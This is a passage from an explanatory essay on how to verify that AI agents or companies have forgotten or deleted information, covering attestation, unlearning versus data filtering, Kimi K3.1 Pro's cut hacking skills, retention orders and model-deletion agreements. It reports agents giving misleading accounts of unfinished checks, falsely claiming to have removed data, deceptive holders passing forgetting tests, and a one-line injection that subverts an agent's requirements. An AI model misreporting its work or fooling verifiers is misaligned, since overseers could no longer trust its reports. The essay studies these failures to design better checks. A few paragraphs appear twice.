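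Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, compared ordinary code and a language model as checkers on identical cases. One agent turned a user's request into a list of requirements that a program could test, and other agents then made a decision. The code caught 78.7% of the 61 decisions that broke the user's requirements, and the language model caught 59.0%. On 28 acceptable decisions, the language model's false alarm rate was 43 percentage points higher than the code's. These results come from Qwen3-8B, a small model. With a second model there was no difference in detection, but only four decisions broke a requirement, so that result is very weak evidence.

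Software can also check some of what agents claim to have done. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol in which a separate service records an agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter. The agent attaches the relevant entries to its messages. The receiving software accepted only 10 of 712 false messages. In all ten, the sender cited a real event that a later one had undone, such as a test that passed before somebody changed the code.

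Ghosh states that the protocol can't prove that something is absent or that a past state still holds, and verifying forgetting would require both. The log could show that the buyer's agent ran a delete command on Monday, but it couldn't rule out that another copy existed or that the agent has stored the price again since.

A language model is more useful for the parts that need judgement. It can suggest where copies might survive, write questions, and read a program's code for ways data could leave. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose checks and examine the evidence, but only ordinary software can award a pass. A check that fails to run counts as "not verified", so a crash or a missing file can't result in a pass.

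The attested program also needs judging. One of the safety filters that Jin and colleagues used missed 46% of unsafe messages, and the enclave would still correctly attest that the filter had run. If the printing firm wants to keep its program private, a language model could read it inside an enclave and issue a verdict tied to the program's hash, an approach that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes. The seller would then have to trust the model's reading, and the firm could try to mislead the model with comments in the code.

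### Who controls what the verifier reads

A verifier agent knows only what reaches it as text. In the NDAI experiment, the researchers invented the attestations, and most of the models still disclosed more after a successful one. If the buyer's firm supplies the checking tool, or runs the server that hosts the seller's agent, it can also invent attestations. The seller's firm should therefore run the checking software on its own machine, get the chip maker's root key independently, and decide in advance which measurement to accept.

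It also has to protect its own agent from tampering. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes software that compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions before the agent runs. But these checks run on the same system as the agent and don't produce signed reports, so they wouldn't help if somebody else controlled that system.

A signature doesn't correct information that was wrong when someone signed it. In a further test, Chen and colleagues added one misleading line to the text that the first agent used to list the user's requirements. The share of runs that ended in a decision breaking the user's requirements rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another model. All these lists had valid signatures. Gopalakrishna points out that zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness. The printing firm could commit to the wrong database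 and then prove that it contains no price from the seller.

An agent can also reach a verdict from conversation alone. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five chatbots that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the claim. When they were then asked to set a test, Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, marked the answers themselves and accepted the user as a developer, although nothing had established who the user was. Claude refused to set a test, and ChatGPT set one but maintained that the test couldn't prove identity. A verifier agent that invents a forgetting test, with no twin or known answer for comparison, could likewise accept a claim of forgetting that the test hasn't established.

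The seller's firm then has to rely on its own agent's account of the check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), some agents reported that they had removed sensitive information when they had not. An agent's claim to have checked an attestation is therefore about as weak as another agent's claim to have forgotten something, and the firm should look at the checking software's own log.

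It would be safer still not to give the seller's agent the 74,000 until the check has passed. The checking software could hold the figure and release it only to an enclave with the right measurement. Until then, the seller's agent couldn't reveal the figure, however persuasively the buyer's agent argued.

Suppose the filter missed 500 hazardous documents out of 500 million, or one in a million. An auditor who read 100,000 documents chosen at random would find at least one of them with probability

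1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

The auditor would do better to search the whole dataset with a different filter and read what it flags.

Even a model trained on perfectly filtered data could use dangerous facts that somebody supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about it. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the passage, but no defence they tried withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. They point out that the ability to use supplied facts can be an advantage when a model stays on a company's servers, because the company could keep sensitive material in a database that only trusted users' sessions can read.

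Researchers disagree about how durable filtering is. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's lack of information doesn't guarantee that it will relearn that information slowly. They also dispute that filtering explains the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on how a company filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared several kinds of filtering with the unlearning method RMU in models of 1.8 billion weights, using medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous text. A model trained on data with individual medical words removed needed 13 times as much further training as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model. A model trained on data with whole documents removed needed only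 1.5 times as much.

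## Which safety promises depend on forgetting, and what each needs

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 30% chance that a holder has kept the information it promised to forget. The verifier runs a test that catches 60% of the holders who kept it and wrongly flags 5% of those who deleted it. (All these numbers are illustrative.) If the holder passes, the chance that it kept the information falls to

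(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.785 ≈ 15%

Now suppose that every holder who keeps the information does so on purpose and passes 97% of the time, like the deceptive submissions in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. After a pass, the chance is

(0.30 × 0.97) / (0.30 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.291 / 0.956 ≈ 30%

so the verifier has learned nothing.

Whether 15% is low enough depends on how much harm a broken promise would do. For the seller of the press, a 15% chance of losing 16,000 euros is an average loss of about 2,400 euros, which many firms would accept. A government worried that a model could help someone make a pathogen would want a much lower probability. A single test with the same false alarm rate could lower the probability from 30% to 1% only if it caught about 98% of the holders who kept the information, including those hiding it.

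### Removing data and controlling outputs

Someone who asks a company to make a model forget may want the company to stop using their data or the model to stop producing certain outputs. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call these aims removal and output suppression in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They argue that people often conflate the two, although achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

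Suppressing information in a model's outputs can leave it in the weights. Even when the information is removed, the model may produce much the same output, because it generalises from whatever data remains. For example, the image model CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contained no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something very like him, because it learned from people's own photos of places such as Disney World. A user can also supply removed facts in the prompt, and the model can then reason from them.

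Deciding how much to remove is also hard. A model could work out the formulas of some toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, but few people want a model that knows no chemistry. Suppression has a different difficulty, since a filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to be able to recognise Spider-Man. Neither approach controls what people do with harmless answers, and a user who already has most of a dangerous recipe may need only one innocent-looking detail. Bogen and colleagues conclude that judges and regulators should ask for reasonable best efforts rather than perfect results.

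Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, accept much of this but still think unlearning is worth having as one of several layers of protection. They suggest that companies rely on cheaper filters for everyday use and on exact or certified methods for legally significant requests, because those methods leave a record that an auditor can examine.

One could also reply that Mickey Mouse is an unusually hard case. His picture is everywhere, while the details of a laboratory technique may appear in only a few hundred papers, so removing those papers could make a real difference. CommonCanvas also meets the twin standard because it was never trained on the unlicensed pictures, and a company that had promised only to leave them out would have kept its promise.

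That last reply is a partial concession, because someone who wanted no pictures of Mickey Mouse would still be unhappy. A verifier therefore has to know whether the holder made a promise about outputs or about data. Behavioural tests suit the first kind of promise, and evidence about the procedure suits the second.

### Dangerous knowledge in models with public weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone whom a misused model could harm relies on the company's promise. The company can't recall the copies, watch how people use them or add a filter later. Anyone can train the model further, and for many unlearning methods, a little training restores most of the knowledge.

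The main alternative is to leave the material out of training. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They searched every training document for terms taken from papers on hazardous biology. In the stricter version, they removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents during the last stage of training and let harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

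The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful topics.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual test, WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A verifier who uses the full set could mistake good guessing for knowledge.

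Filtering also changes what the verifier has to check. If the filter caught everything, the released model never saw the targeted material and has nothing to forget. The verifier instead has to check what the company trained on, which requires access to the data and some evidence that the released weights came from it. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run isn't feasible, since Maheri and colleagues estimate that one would take nearly 2,900 years for a much smaller model. An auditor would probably have to work inside the company.

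Reading a random sample of the data would not be enough. Suppose the filter missed 500 hazardous documents out of 500 million, or one in a million. An auditor who read 100,000 documents chosen at random would find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

The auditor would do better to search the whole dataset with a different filter and read what it flags.

Even a perfect filter doesn't stop a model from using dangerous facts that somebody supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no defence they tried withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. They point out that the ability to use supplied facts can be an advantage when a model stays on a company's servers, because the company could keep sensitive material in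 a database and let only trusted users' sessions read it.

Researchers disagree about how durable filtering is. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that lacks information may still relearn it quickly. They also dispute that filtering explains the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured.

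Filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on how a company filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared several kinds of filtering with RMU in models of 1.8 billion weights, using medical text as a harmless stand-in. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model trained on data with individual medical words removed needed 13 times as much further training as the RMU model. A model trained on data with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

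A company can also use the removed documents during training to push the model away from their subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a training set. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they applied one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

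| Weights in the model | Documents filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | Single words filtered | Documents filtered, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression helps more as the models grow, while filtering whole documents helps slightly less. But with document filtering alone, the largest model caught up after training on only about a novel's worth of text. Suppression raised that to about twenty novels, which is still only 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model. On medical exam questions, the lead over word-by-word filtering had also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

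These numbers look far worse for filtering than those of O'Brien and colleagues, probably in part because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical text just by picking up its style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of particular facts. A verifier who wants to know whether a model could help someone do harm should give more weight to tests of factual knowledge.

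Developers of biological models already rely on filtering their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly three trillion weights, and said it had cut the model's hacking skills before making the weights public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so the company didn't start again from filtered data. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training. The company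 traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, and removed both.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test of writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. The earlier K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Further training without the cuts added 57.2 points, so the cuts prevented about a sixth of the gain. The rest probably came from general coding practice, which Moonshot kept. This fits Bogen and colleagues' argument, since removing the hacking data left most of the hacking ability.

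Moonshot's stated aim was that its public weights should not advance the frontier of what AI can do in cyberattacks, not that the model should be unable to hack. It says the model is still behind the best closed ones. A verifier can partly check this, because anyone can download the weights and test them against other models. Two government bodies had already jointly assessed K3's hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). But nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the comparison that shows what the cuts achieved, because that requires the uncut version.

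Before a company releases a model's weights publicly, an outside team should train the model further on the dangerous subject, give it relevant documents and tools, and compare it with a model that never saw the material. Passing a list of questions is far from enough, and a failure discovered after release can't be repaired. If the company keeps the weights private, suppressing the knowledge may be adequate, as long as somebody repeats the tests after every update.

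### Services that promise not to keep conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles, and firms paste in contracts and source code. Both rely on the provider to delete this text when it says it will. If it doesn't, the text could reach a thief, an employee or the other side in a lawsuit.

The best-known test of such a promise came in May 2025, when the judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had told users that it removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order made this untrue for most ChatGPT users until late September, when the obligation to keep new chats ended. By then, someone who broke into the stored logs could in principle have found more than five months of deleted chats instead of one month's worth.

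No test of ChatGPT's behaviour would have revealed the change, because the logs were separate from anything the model read. A user who asked about a deleted chat would have got the same answers before and after the order. The two pass rates in the calculation above are therefore equal, and a pass doesn't change the verifier's estimate.

The order did not affect customers with zero-data-retention contracts, since OpenAI was not storing their conversations. Not storing data has a practical advantage over deleting it later, because a court can order a company that holds data for 30 days to hold it longer, and erasure laws usually make exceptions for legal obligations like this one. A court could also order a company to start storing data, but in a system like Apple's, the company would have to run different server software, and the new version would appear in the public log.

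For ordinary conversations, a contract and an occasional audit of the provider's storage may be enough. A law firm or a hospital has more to lose and might reasonably ask for attested enclaves. Either way, customers should ask what the provider will do if a court intervenes, and how soon it will tell them.

### Erasure rights and orders to delete models

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can demand that an organisation erase their personal data, with exceptions. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a similar request, or 90 with an extension. A company can usually meet that deadline for a database, but retraining a large model for each request would be far too expensive. Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still disagree about whether the GDPR right extends to trained models.

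European law has sometimes accepted suppression. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to hide certain links from people searching in EU countries, but not necessarily delete the information from its own storage. The European Data Protection Board set a stricter standard for AI models in a December 2024 opinion. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through questions, is insignificant, and authorities must consider all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use. A model that has only suppressed the data could fail this test if its weights are public, because further training is an obvious way to try to recover the data.

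The opinion also says that authorities can order a company to erase a dataset, or even a whole model, if it processed the data unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already issued such orders. In 2021 it acted against Everalbum, a photo app company that had promised to delete the pictures of users who closed their accounts but had kept the pictures. The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete them, along with any models or algorithms it had developed with them. As evidence, Everalbum had to give the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so.

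A sworn statement is better evidence than an agent's "I have forgotten it", because a person who lies in one can go to prison, and colleagues who know the truth may report it. But it offers little protection against carelessness. The printing firm's director could honestly swear that the 74,000-euro figure was gone without knowing that the memory software had copied it into a history table. FTC orders normally also let the agency demand records, interview staff and pose as a customer. While posing as a customer, the agency could use the planted patterns that Sommer and colleagues recommend to regulators.

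It is easier to check that a company has deleted a whole model than that a model has unlearned one person's data, because the checker only has to establish whether the company still has the model, not what the model retains. But deletion also destroys everything the model learned lawfully. Hutson and colleagues therefore want the remedy to match the harm, with targeted unlearning for lesser violations and deletion of the model for serious ones. A regulator who chooses unlearning saves the company money but has a much harder time verifying the result, and should probably make the company pay for the verification.

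### Secrets between negotiating agents

In the talks over the press, only the seller relies on the promise, and the loss is limited. Suppose the seller's agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the firm will keep the figure and a 50% chance that it will come back to bargain again. Revealing the figure then costs

0.30 × 0.50 × 16,000 = 2,400 euros

on average. It would make no sense to pay an auditor 5,000 euros to prevent this, but software can check an attestation in milliseconds.

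The secret also loses its value with time. Once somebody buys the press, the seller no longer cares who knows the lowest price it would have accepted. A promise to forget that price need only hold for a few months, so a one-year penalty clause may cover the whole risk. But if a company reveals a chemical process or a customer list during merger talks, a competitor could profit from the information for many years.

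A test after the talks can't undo a leak. At most, it helps the seller decide whether to deal with the firm again. So before sharing a valuable secret, the seller needs evidence from an attested enclave that it will be forgotten.

### Promises to delete a model

A company might promise to destroy a model that turned out to be dangerous, or two states might agree to destroy models above some level of ability. Each state would then rely on the other to comply, and one that secretly kept its models could gain a large advantage.

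A model is easier to check for than a price because it is much larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so even at half a byte each, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, more than a thousand times the space that samdorey hopes to leave unwiped on a server. A memory wipe could therefore show quite convincingly that no complete copy remained on a particular machine. But 1.4 terabytes fits on one ordinary disk, which somebody could carry out of the building before an inspection.

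The checks would have to start long before the deletion, ideally when training begins. If the only connection out of a data centre carried 100 megabits a second, sending the file would take

1.4 × 10^12 × 8 / 10^8 = 112,000 seconds

or about 31 hours, long enough for a monitor to notice. Guards would have to count the disks, and every machine that ever held the weights would have to be on the list. Cankaya's plan for checking agreements between rival states combines memory wipes with measures of this kind. If the company has already published the weights, there is no point in promising to delete them.

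Destroying the weights may not eliminate the model's abilities, either. The company may still have the data and code to train it again, or a smaller model trained on the original's answers. An agreement would have to cover these too, as the FTC's order covered both Everalbum's pictures and the models made from them. Otherwise, deletion only delays the company by the time it takes to retrain the model.
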